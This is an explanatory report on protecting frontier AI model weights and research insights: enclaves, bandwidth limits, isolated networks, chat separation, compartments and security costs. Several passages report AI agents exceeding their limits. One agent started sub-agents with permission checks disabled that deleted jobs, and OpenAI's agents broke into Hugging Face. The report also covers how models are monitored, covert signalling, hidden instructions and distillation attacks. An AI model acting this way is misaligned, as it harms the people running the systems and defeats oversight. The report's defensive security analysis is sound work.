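The two-person rule also doesn't reliably stop the people it covers. Two colleagues can collude, or one can approve a request out of habit. Anthropic says its current protections don't aim to stop "sophisticated insiders," which it defines as those who have access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes everyone who can legitimately start a two-person request.

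### Encryption while the model runs

If an attacker takes over the computer that hosts the accelerators, two-person approval for employees won't help. The accelerator-only decryption that Thiergart and colleagues propose would keep the weights unreadable even then. It depends on the following steps:

1. The accelerator carries a secret identity key from the factory. When it starts, it records which internal software it has loaded and signs the record.
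2. A separate service checks the signature. It releases the key to the weights only to a genuine accelerator running approved software.
3. The accelerator closes part of its memory to the host computer before it decrypts the weights, and reopens that part only after it has encrypted the results.

A large model runs on many accelerators at once, so the accelerators must also encrypt the data they send each other. Otherwise someone could read the data by attaching a device to the cables between them.

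Current hardware has another gap besides the dependence of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on the host's processor. An attacker who controls the host may be able to run approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one operation might copy data from one part of the chip's memory to another, and a second might send the contents of the destination to a user as an answer. Both are necessary and harmless in normal use, but an attacker could use the first to copy the weights to that destination and the second to send them out.

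The accelerator's own software could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, works this way, and its security doesn't depend on trusting the host's processor. Alternatively, a lab can merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. This doesn't require the chipmaker's help, but it complicates the lab's software.

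Chipmakers need years to add security features, and labs have to ask for them before a design is final. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) listed a study of using the encryption built into chips throughout model research as one of several candidate projects. By April the company had chosen two others. A lab planning for the next few years should use the encryption its chips offer but assume that a state attacker who controls the host may get past it.

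### Inside a weight enclave

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would confine all work on the most sensitive models to an isolated network, with no connection to the internet or the ordinary office network. The weights would be kept in a more restricted part of the isolated network, called a weight enclave. The few jobs that need direct access to the weights would take place there, and most other research would happen in the wider isolated network.

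An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. This rules out interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command, sees the result at once and types another. Interactive coding is very common in AI research, but it would let anyone who controlled the researcher's session read the weights with a few lines of unreviewed code. Under the draft's rule, a researcher investigating a failed training run has to write a diagnostic program, test it elsewhere on a model that needs less protection, have it signed and wait for the output. She has to repeat these steps for each follow-up question.

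This would restrict AI systems that run their own experiments even more, since they write code much faster than people can review it. Thiergart and colleagues propose that these systems run their experiments outside the enclave, in confined environments with few permissions. A powerful model inside could send out a high-level plan, and less capable models outside could write the code and carry out the plan.

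Each enclave must fit in one building. A lab may have several, but no network may connect them directly, and anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. This is a serious problem for a lab that wants to train one model across several data centers, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. The draft speculates that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of drives a day, but it leaves open whether such training is feasible.

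Data can also leak through the faint radio signals that working chips give off. Someone with a nearby receiver may be able to interpret these signals, and an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for shielded racks that weaken the signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

### How long a copy would take

The enclave's last defense is a device that physically can't send data out faster than a set rate. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce this limit so that it holds even if an undetected intruder controls every computer inside. They have not yet proposed a specific rate, which should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

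A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary office speed, an intruder would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to copy it, so a copy started on Friday evening would finish on Sunday afternoon.

| Outbound limit | Full model, 2 TB | Compressed copy, 500 GB | Smaller model, 20 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 44 hours |
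| 100 kbit/s | 5 years | 15 months | 19 days |
| 10 kbit/s | 51 years | 13 years | 185 days |

A compressed copy stores each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. It usually performs somewhat worse than the original, but a thief may not mind. Making one would require running a compression program inside the enclave, which the rule on signed code is meant to prevent. But many developers compress their own models to make them cheaper to run, so a suitable file may already be there. The lab should base the size limit on the smallest file worth stealing.

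A lab also has to compare these times with how long an intruder might go unnoticed. Microsoft took about six or seven weeks to find Midnight Blizzard in its email. A limit of 1 megabit per second looks safe against a two-terabyte file, but in seven weeks it would let an intruder take 529 gigabytes, slightly more than the whole compressed copy. A lab may therefore need a limit a hundred times lower, 10 kilobits per second, which would hold the intruder to about 5 gigabytes over the same period.

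Slow copying also makes the theft less useful. AI models become outdated within a few years, so a copy that takes 13 years to steal will have little value. At 100 kilobits per second, the thief could have the compressed copy in 15 months, when it may still be worth having.

The limit has to apply to the enclave as a whole. If a lab allows each of 100 computers to send 1 megabit per second, an intruder who controls them all can send 100 megabits per second and finish copying the weights in 44 hours. Extra enclaves weaken the limit in the same way, because an intruder in ten enclaves that hold the same model could take a different tenth from each, cutting the time from 51 years to about five.

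### Text messages, recipes and files

A limit of 10 kilobits per second is enough for text messages because people don't type much. If 1,000 people each wrote 25 messages of 200 bytes a day, they would produce 5 megabytes in total. At that rate, sending as much data as the two-terabyte model contains would take about 1,100 years.

If everyone types during the same eight hours, their messages together average only 1.4 kilobits per second, well under the limit. A lab could in principle let 1,000 people exchange text with the outside world through a connection whose outbound limit makes copying the weights impractical.

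The lab could not protect its algorithmic insights with the same bandwidth limit. A 4-kilobyte training recipe would get through in about three seconds. To make it take a year, the lab would have to lower the limit to roughly one character every two hours, which would make the chat unusable. Labs have to protect insights by controlling who knows them and where those people can discuss them.

The argument for text also fails if people can attach files. If each of the 1,000 people can send one 100-megabyte file a day, chat can carry 100 gigabytes a day, and the time needed to move two terabytes falls from 1,100 years to 20 days. A hardware limit on outbound data would still hold, but large attachments would queue for hours and staff would press for a higher limit. Chat that crosses the boundary should therefore carry only text.

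### AI agents and paying customers

AI agents write much more than people do. Suppose 1,000 agents use a model inside the enclave, and each receives 50 tokens a second around the clock. At about four bytes per token, that comes to 200 kilobytes a second. A bandwidth limit high enough to allow this would also let an intruder copy the two-terabyte model in 116 days.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the flow by removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the text, the time needed to copy the weights rises to about three years. The lab can also move the systems that use the most data into the enclave, where their traffic doesn't count toward the limit, but each one adds code that could contain a flaw.

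Paying customers create a larger problem. Suppose they receive 100 billion tokens a day, or 400 gigabytes of text. In five days, the answers would contain as much data as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a lab needs other controls if it isn't. Spreading the model over more data centers reduces the traffic at each one but creates more copies. A lab can therefore protect a model much better while only its own staff use it than after it goes on sale.

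Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes a prototype that tests whether outputs came from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built it mainly to detect tampering with its models, but this kind of check could also make theft harder. If an intruder replaced answers with pieces of the weights file, the check could detect that the model hadn't written them. It would have to run on a machine the intruder didn't control, and the intruder might still hide small amounts of data by choosing between equally plausible words.

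### Anthropic's bandwidth limits

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on the rate of outbound data, together with its protections for ASL-3, the third of its AI safety levels. To introduce the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped it detect suspicious transfers. Anthropic said it wanted to lower the rates over time until an intruder would find it very hard to take the weights unnoticed. It added that it might eventually have to put weights on isolated networks, and that the limits were a step in that direction.

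By February 2026, Anthropic was listing the limits first among ten notable controls on its weights. It said they made stealing several terabytes slower and easier to detect, but didn't claim they made it impractical. Anthropic hasn't published the rates, so outsiders can't work out how long a copy would take. Another control rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen token from his own computer. The August report kept all ten controls, but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic removed caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six.

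In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built small prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future." The prototypes did not focus on corresponding physical security, which the company had given lower priority than other work. It has since added goals for securing its data centers.

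These measures are not yet enough to stop OC4 or OC5 attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover state operations that target the company with new methods of attack, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes no frontier lab can currently stop such operations.

A bandwidth limit that only slows a thief also depends on someone noticing the theft, and Anthropic has had gaps in its monitoring. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the company's logs nor its automated monitoring covered that employee's use of AI. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. People found out because the jobs had disappeared, a clue that a program quietly copying data at a permitted speed would not have left.

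### Ways around an outbound limit

The limit covers only data that leaves through the device enforcing it. Stores sell fingernail-sized memory cards that hold two terabytes, and a person can carry one out of a building in minutes. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two custodians to be present whenever anyone is in the protected area, with everyone else under escort. The encrypted drives that move between enclaves need the same care, since each may hold the entire model, and the key must travel separately for the encryption to help.

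An insider can also raise the limit. If the limit is a setting in a network switch, an administrator can change it from a desk, perhaps citing an urgent transfer. If the hardware is slow, someone has to enter the building and replace it or connect a second cable. Two people should approve any change, and the security team should compare the amount of data leaving the enclave with the amount it expects. The lab should also regularly try to smuggle out a large, harmless file to find forgotten exits, such as a backup service or a maintenance connection that bypasses the device.

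Emergency exceptions to the data transfer limit need an end date. Raising the limit from 10 kilobits to 100 megabits per second for even one weekend gives an intruder who is already inside enough time to copy the whole model.

#### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor that collects enough of a model's answers may not need the weights file, because it can train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The copy will not be exact and may lack some of the original's abilities, but it can be much better than what the competitor could have made alone. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack, which covers getting around the company's controls to collect a model's outputs systematically and without authorization in order to train another model.

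A limit on outbound traffic does little to stop a competitor from collecting a model's transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it gathers about 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement on high-risk tasks. At 20 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts take up 200 megabytes. Under a limit of 10 kilobits per second, sending them would take 44 hours, while sending the two-terabyte weights would take 51 years. If the model is on public sale, the competitor can collect transcripts as a customer, without breaking into the lab's network.

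Labs therefore try to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic summarizes its models' reasoning before showing it to users. For Claude Fable 5, it also has a smaller model rewrite much of the text that appears between an agent's actions. In Anthropic's tests, these measures clearly reduced what a copying model learned about coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. The company describes them as "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them. Anthropic (2026) reports one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models among the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

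Better defenses against distillation may put the weights at greater risk. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive by comparison as it checks customers more strictly and makes its models' answers harder to copy.

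## Working and talking on an isolated network

An algorithmic insight is small enough to pass in seconds through any limit on outbound data that still lets people work. A lab that wants to keep its best ideas from a state therefore has to control where people work on them and discuss them. At the highest security levels, both happen on an isolated network, and researchers have one chat system inside that network and another outside it.

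### The SL5 Task Force

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a group founded in March 2025 to make RAND's highest security level achievable for frontier labs. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology that includes lab executives, national security leaders, chip suppliers and data center operators. By March 2026, it had about 100 people on its technical side. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, but note that the people they thank may not endorse the whole draft.

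The group wants labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft, version 0.1, mainly covers measures that a lab has to start years ahead, and leaves several large questions open. MATS, a research training program, reports that Thiergart's team is also building mock data centers to this standard in coordination with frontier labs.

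### Offices without phones or windows

The isolated network can include offices in several cities as well as data centers. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that very few frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data center. The draft solves this problem by allowing a researcher in San Francisco to use chips in another state.

Her office, like every room with a computer on the network, would have to follow rules based on those for US intelligence facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier against sound and radio signals. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them, and people enter one at a time through two interlocking doors. All equipment is wired. Phones and wireless headphones stay outside, and the draft also bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing.

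Colleagues in different cities therefore can't hold a video call about secret work. They have to type or travel, so they will probably depend on text chat even more than before. The draft's list of banned equipment doesn't include text chat.

The recorder that OpenAI found in September 2026 shows why a lab has to protect rooms as well as computers. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. An isolated network can't stop such a device from recording speech, but searches at the door might. The FBI says that a camera OpenAI then added to the room filmed the suspect checking behind the television. The draft's ban on cameras would rule out that method, so a lab would have to rely on cameras in the corridor. OpenAI's corridor cameras had already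 recorded the same employee near the room about six times.

The draft's rule that everyone except weight custodians needs an escort looks unworkable for a large office. If 500 researchers work there and one custodian can watch ten of them, the lab needs 50 custodians on duty, but it wants as few people as possible in that role. A lab would probably need a lighter rule for offices where nobody can reach the weights directly.

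#### Links between cities

The draft calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, at each end of a link between two sites, so that an attacker who knows a flaw in one product must still get past the other. Traffic then passes through four devices, and a safe design closes the link if any of them fails. If each device works 99.9% of the time, the link will be down for about 35 hours a year, compared with 17.5 hours for a link with one device at each end. The draft does not settle whether to add backup devices. A lab can run a copy of the chat server in each office so that people in the same city can still talk to each other when the link is down.

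Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryptors can secure a long-distance connection against a state. They are writing about links between weight enclaves, but the same doubt applies to a link that carries research discussions.

### Bringing in outside material

Researchers need papers, datasets and software from outside. Under the draft, these first go to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. A detector there scans anything an AI model might read, including text, code, images and audio, for malicious content. It quarantines whatever looks suspicious, and a person decides whether to let it through. If there is too much for people to read, they can check a sample. The lab also records which version of the detector scanned each item, so that it can rescan old material when the detector improves.

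The screening will miss some attacks. The draft describes the best available detectors as insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. A web page with hidden instructions may therefore reach an AI agent inside the network. The agent would have no connection for sending secrets out, but it could still sabotage an experiment.

*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short essay for labs' chief information security officers, proposes cheap ways to prepare for working on an isolated network. A lab could record, with employees' consent, which websites they use and find a replacement for each. It could download Wikipedia, and it could buy some employees a separate computer for social media and ask how they like it. A language model on the isolated network can replace many other searches, especially when someone can describe a thing but doesn't know its name. Documentation for less common software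 is harder to replace because much of it is difficult to download in a searchable form.

### Freer experiments

Work on the wider isolated network is less restricted than in a weight enclave, and people and AI systems can try out code that nobody has fully reviewed. A researcher might spend the morning testing a training method on a small model, changing a line and rerunning it every few minutes. She needs tested and signed code only when she moves the method to the large model in the enclave.

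The code, results and chat on the wider network therefore contain many readable insights. The outbound limit around the enclave doesn't protect them, so their security depends on the wider network's isolation and on the people who use that network.

### Two chat systems

A chat server inside the isolated network can work much like an ordinary one, with channels, search and an AI agent that runs on the lab's own model. The lab has to host the server itself and bring in updates through the staging area. Restricted channels and automatic deletion are still useful, because any insider who can open a channel can copy from it.

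Ordinary chat continues outside for subjects that reveal nothing about the research. Some subjects have to be split between the two.

| Subject | Inside the isolated network | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased training method | Everything | Nothing, including its codeword |
| Failed training run | Cause, logs and repair | A request to come in |
| Bug in public software | How the lab uses the software | A general example of the bug |
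| Hiring | Which skills a secret project lacks | Interview times and published job ads |
| Released products | Unreleased changes | Customer complaints and known faults |
| Lunch and holidays | If people like | Yes |

People in the shielded office can't see ordinary chat on their phones. To read it, they have to walk to a computer in an area that has no connection to the protected systems, though it can be in the same building. A salesperson with a question for a researcher may wait until lunchtime for an answer. Sales and support staff may never need accounts on the inner system, and not giving them accounts leaves fewer people with access for a spy to recruit.

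### How text crosses

Messages can enter the isolated network through the staging area, like any other outside data. The draft gives no procedure for sending messages out. It prohibits every connection to an outside network, so a lab that follows it strictly has to carry outgoing text by hand, on paper or a single-use disc.

A somewhat less strict lab could use one-way hardware, which the US government's general security controls mention as an option. In an optical version, one end of a fiber has only a transmitter and the other has only a receiver. An incoming link of this kind can't carry secrets out, even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends. Outgoing text needs a second device and much more checking:

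1. The sender types the message into a form that accepts only plain text, up to perhaps 500 characters.
2. Software copies the visible letters into a new message, which removes hidden characters and formatting. It stops messages that contain codewords, code or long random strings.
3. A second person reads the message, then approves it with a physical security key or sends it back.
4. The device sends the approved text, and the lab keeps a record of who wrote it and who approved it.

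The second person has to know the project well enough to recognize what a sentence reveals. A security officer may miss a number from which a competitor could infer how the model works. A teammate would notice it but may want the answer as badly as the sender does. A lab may need both for sensitive projects.

Reviewers' time limits traffic across the boundary far more than bandwidth does. If 1,000 people each sent 25 messages a day across it and each message took one minute to check, the lab would need 417 hours of review a day, or 52 full-time reviewers. At one message per person per day, two reviewers would be almost enough. The lab therefore can't let conversations flow freely between its two chat systems, and most have to stay on one side.

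A reviewer also can't detect a code that the sender has agreed on with someone outside, such as "thanks" for one meaning and "thank you" for another. A spy who hid ten bits in each message and sent one message a day would need almost nine years to send a 4-kilobyte training recipe. The spy could memorize the recipe's main idea in an afternoon, so hidden codes are the smaller danger.

#### One researcher's question

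Suppose a researcher finds that a model gets worse whenever she uses the lab's new method for rounding numbers. She suspects a bug in a public math library. On an ordinary network, she would paste her code into a chat channel or a public forum and might have an answer within an hour.

On the isolated network, she first asks the AI assistant and her colleagues in the inner chat. They can see her real code, and asking them settles most such questions in minutes. This time nobody knows the answer, so she drafts a message to the library's developers. Her first draft mentions the size of the model's layers and the order in which the method rounds the layers. The reviewer sends it back because an expert could reconstruct the method from those two facts.

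She writes a ten-line program that reproduces the bug with random numbers and common sizes. The reviewer approves it as an exception to the form's ban on code, and a colleague outside posts it without naming the project. The developers answer the next morning that a newer version fixes the problem. Their written reply reaches her within minutes, but the new version has to go through the staging area. She has lost a day, and the post has revealed only that somebody uses this function.

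#### An outage at two in the morning

Suppose a storage system fails at 2 a.m. and stops a training run. With ordinary tools, the engineer on call would see a graph on her phone and log in from home. On the isolated network, the details appear only in the inner chat. A member of the night shift leaves the shielded office, phones her and asks her to come in, but they can't discuss the fault until she arrives.

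Once inside, she finds an error in the storage company's software. The company's staff can't log in to look at it, so she copies the error number into the release form, a colleague approves it, and she phones the company from outside the shielded area. The company has a fix ready, but it must be screened and tested first. If the lab kept an earlier version inside, going back to it may be the fastest safe solution.

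The pressure to make an exception is greatest when a storage fault leaves thousands of expensive chips idle. Someone will suggest connecting a laptop with a mobile modem for ten minutes so that the storage supplier can help. A lab can prepare by vetting a few of the supplier's engineers and keeping manuals and spare parts on site.

A lab may also want an automatic alarm that can reach people at home. Suppose the alarm uses a one-way device whose every message must be one of 16 fixed codes, so each message carries four bits. An intruder who controlled the device and sent a code every minute could get a 4-kilobyte recipe out in less than six days. With a limit of ten codes a day, the same recipe would take more than two years, although the timing of the codes could carry a little more information.

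### Careless talk outside

The morning after the outage, someone may thank the night shift in an ordinary channel for saving the big run. An intruder who reads this learns that a large run is in progress and when it stopped. Other revealing messages are just as easy to post. A recruiter might ask who knows an expert in a certain kind of memory design, or a researcher might move a dinner because "the new results are too good to leave." AI makes it much easier to collect thousands of such messages and work out what a team is doing.

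Speech is as hard to control as chat. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought spying through people was highly feasible for attackers at every level. They saw major risks in casual conversations, social events and conference talks, where employees can accidentally reveal sensitive information.

A lab needs a quick procedure for when someone puts secret text on an ordinary system. US government offices call this a spill, and their staff have to find and clean every device that received the text. A lab can have administrators delete the message and list everyone who opened it. If the channel was large, the lab should assume that an attacker has read the message too. People must be able to report their own mistakes without fearing for their jobs, or they will delete the message themselves and say nothing.

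### Experience with classified networks

The US military and intelligence agencies have used chat on separate networks for more than twenty years. One network carries ordinary business, another carries material up to Secret, and a third carries Top Secret intelligence. Staff often have a separate computer for each network at the same desk. In Iraq and Afghanistan, military staff coordinated urgent operations in text chat rooms on classified networks. People can do fast, difficult work this way, although a soldier passing on a location needs the open internet less than an AI researcher does.

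Isolating a network makes remote attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to isolated networks among the ways to attack a lab. In 2008, a worm spread through classified and unclassified US military networks. The Pentagon later said the infection began when someone put a flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The military temporarily banned such drives in response.

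The best-known losses came from people who had permission to be on the network. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from the Secret network, some of them onto a rewritable music CD. Investigators learned of the copying because Manning described it to a stranger in an online chat, and the stranger reported it. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator rights, took a huge collection of files from the National Security Agency. The agency then said it would require two people for some administrator tasks.

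Locked-down terminals can prevent much of this bulk copying. The essay *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* describes laptops with no USB ports, printer output or external display connection. The user can read and type, but all files stay on a remote system, which can lock the laptop if the user behaves oddly. A lab could use such terminals throughout its isolated network.

They are much less effective for short secrets. Someone who writes 20 words a minute can copy a 4-kilobyte recipe by hand in about 40 minutes. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, began in 2022 by typing out classified text and posting it on Discord. He worried that someone would catch him copying text at work, so he took documents home and photographed them. His superiors had seen him taking notes and had warned him, but he kept his access. He was arrested in April 2023.

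Senior people can be careless too. In March 2025, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted the times of planned air strikes in a Signal group that a journalist had joined by accident. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the details matched information military commanders had sent Hegseth as Secret. The classified network had worked properly, but he had retyped information from it into a more convenient app.

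An isolated network would still block the easiest kind of theft from a lab, which is uploading files to an outside account. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested*, a 2024 indictment accused a Google engineer of moving AI trade secrets from the company's network to his personal account. On an isolated network, he would have had to memorize the secrets or carry them past a search at the door.

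### Compartments

Compartments limit how much any one insider can take, but they also keep useful information from people who need it. Governments have been harmed both by sharing too little and by sharing too much. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, an official commission criticized US agencies for failing to share what they knew. The agencies then opened more of their databases to each other. Manning could therefore read diplomatic cables from all over the world while working on Iraq. After Manning leaked the cables, the State Department cut its cable database off from the Secret network.

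AI research has the same conflict, because a new method often combines ideas from different fields. Suppose a lab divides its secrets into ten compartments, which form 45 possible pairs. A researcher with access to three compartments can combine ideas across only three of those pairs, or 7%. The lab can give a few people access to all ten so they can look for connections, but a spy who recruits one of them gets the secrets in every compartment.

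Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, was a closed site where scientists could discuss their work openly with one another. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider project, wanted strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him to let the scientists discuss one another's problems at a weekly meeting. The work went quickly, but one scientist, Klaus Fuchs, was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Tighter compartments would have reduced what he heard from others, but his own job gave him access to much of what he passed on.

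Thiergart thinks that compartments as strict as the US government's would reduce productivity at AI labs too much. People also resist them. A security practitioner commenting on *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically* explains that someone has to find a way for people to do their work with less access than it currently requires, while those people threaten to join a competitor if the work gets harder.

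#### OpenAI's restrictions in 2025

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply limited who could hear about its most sensitive projects. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the company called this "information tenting." While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, only employees admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices.

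The policy caused friction between teams. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays one person's complaint that staff had "everything or nothing." OpenAI later gave more people access to the particular parts they needed. This approach is more useful, but someone has to decide who can access each part and keep the lists up to date.

OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some doors and kept some of its technology on offline computers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that internal systems stayed off the internet unless someone explicitly approved a connection. This is weaker than a fully isolated network because each approved connection is a way in or out.

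OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* recounts that OpenAI began to tighten its security in 2024 and moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation. Information tents and fingerprint scanners can't prevent that, but they do help against spies and employees who talk too freely.

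Restrictions on talk need matching restrictions on code, because an employee outside a tent who can open the project's code can learn about the project without overhearing anything. More than a year after the Financial Times report, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

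A lab also has to enforce its rules. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company parted with three researchers over violations of its procedures. If a lab dismisses people for every slip, they will stop reporting spills. It has to reserve dismissal for deliberate or repeated violations, and make the approved way of sharing an idea fast enough that researchers use it.

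## What the security costs

A lab that tightens its security buys equipment and buildings, gives up computing power, and finishes some models later. Its researchers exchange fewer ideas, some people it wants to hire go elsewhere, and it can share less with outside safety researchers. OpenAI has published a useful figure for part of the lost computing power. Public figures for spending and delay are rough, and the evidence on the other effects is mostly expert opinion.

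Frontier labs generally don't publish what they spend on security staff, hardware and audits. Nevo estimates that full-scale data centers at SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. Much of that would presumably pay for chips and power that a lab needs anyway, so the estimate is a poor guide to the extra cost of security.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI described what it gave up to quickly tighten security on its research systems. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

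OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." The company was responding to both the July break-in and early test results from an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself.

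The company gave a figure for only one part of the work, monitoring its models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that cost more to run. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

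This monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, which is much less than 20% of OpenAI's total compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not disclose what share of its compute is monitored and will not pass the cost on to customers. Monitoring would add 5% to OpenAI's total compute if the monitored work used a quarter of it, and 1% if the work used a twentieth.

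There is no public figure for the cost of the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes experts who estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing power to investigate the July break-in, but that is a separate cost. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing pays about $27 million a day, so leaving every chip idle for two weeks would waste $384 million. OpenAI's pause was much narrower. Other research and product work continued, and a lab can often use idle chips for something else.

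#### Which of these controls hinder spies

OpenAI designed these controls mainly to contain its own AI agents. The judgments in this table suggest that some would also hinder a human spy.

| Control | Effect on the lab's AI agents | Effect on a human spy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation for untrusted code | Confines programs that a model writes | Strong, because it also confines malicious components |
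| Separation from the internet and between networks | Stops one compromised job from opening a way out | Strong, because stolen files need a way out too |
| Fewer shared services and permanent permissions | Leaves agents less to exploit | Strong, because a stolen account opens less |
| Better security logs and simulated attacks | Reveals gaps in containment | Moderate, if the security team acts on what it finds |
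| Monitoring of models' reasoning and activity | Detects attempts to break rules | Weak, unless the spy works through a monitored model |
| More alignment training | Makes harmful actions less likely | Weak, though an agent may refuse a spy's instructions |

The 20% figure therefore covers a control that does little against most spies. Isolating networks and removing permissions would do much more, but OpenAI gave no separate cost for that work, so its figure is a poor guide to what SL4 or SL5 would cost.

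OpenAI's stricter standards have continued to delay its models. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and said that month that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The November release doesn't show whether the large training run from August has resumed. A delay caused by a model's behavior is also weak evidence of what it costs to keep out spies.

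### Collaboration and hiring

The burden on researchers rises steeply with the security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect very little burden at ISL1 and ISL2. They expect staff to notice ISL3, which they compare to what security-conscious defense contractors already do. At ISL4, the lab reviews what employees publish, restricts their foreign travel and requires them to report certain relationships. Employees can work remotely only from approved places. At ISL5, they can't do secret work remotely at all, and the lab may need living quarters on site.

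ISL5 also bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so a lab couldn't appoint a few people to look for connections among them. No public study measures how much slower a frontier research team works under such rules. Anthropic built its small prototypes of isolated networks partly to find out.

Strict vetting makes hiring harder. Thiergart estimated informally in 2025 that a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff were not US citizens, and that some of them held positions the labs could not refill. She considers US security clearances too slow for the industry and wants a new system open to anyone who is willing to help and can pass its checks.

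Thiergart and colleagues outline a private version of government vetting. Employees fill in a disclosure form modeled on the government's, and the lab interviews candidates for the most sensitive roles, along with their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months for ordinary staff and every 13 months for weight custodians. People in sensitive roles must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and custodians also face restrictions after they leave.

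Nobody knows how many engineers would refuse these terms. If 5% of a 2,000-person lab resigned and each job stayed empty for six months, the lab would lose 50 person-years of work. That figure leaves out the secrets the departing employees would still know and might take to a competitor with weaker security.

### Outside safety researchers

Security rules can also cut a lab off from people who might find dangerous flaws in its models. CBS News reported on October 1, 2026, that three researchers on OpenAI's safety team had left the company after what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. They had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

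These are accusations, and they don't establish whether the information would have helped a spy or whether the researchers had a good reason to share it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing its rules. A small safety organization probably has weaker security than a frontier lab, so a state could steal whatever the lab's employees had sent there, even if they sent it with good intentions.

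The case for sharing is also strong, because a lab has commercial reasons to overlook or play down problems with its own models. OpenAI itself brought in two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models behaved in the July break-in, according to The Next Web. Employees who see a colleague dismissed for an unapproved disclosure may stop talking to such groups even when the rules allow it. There is no public measure of how much safety work is lost this way.

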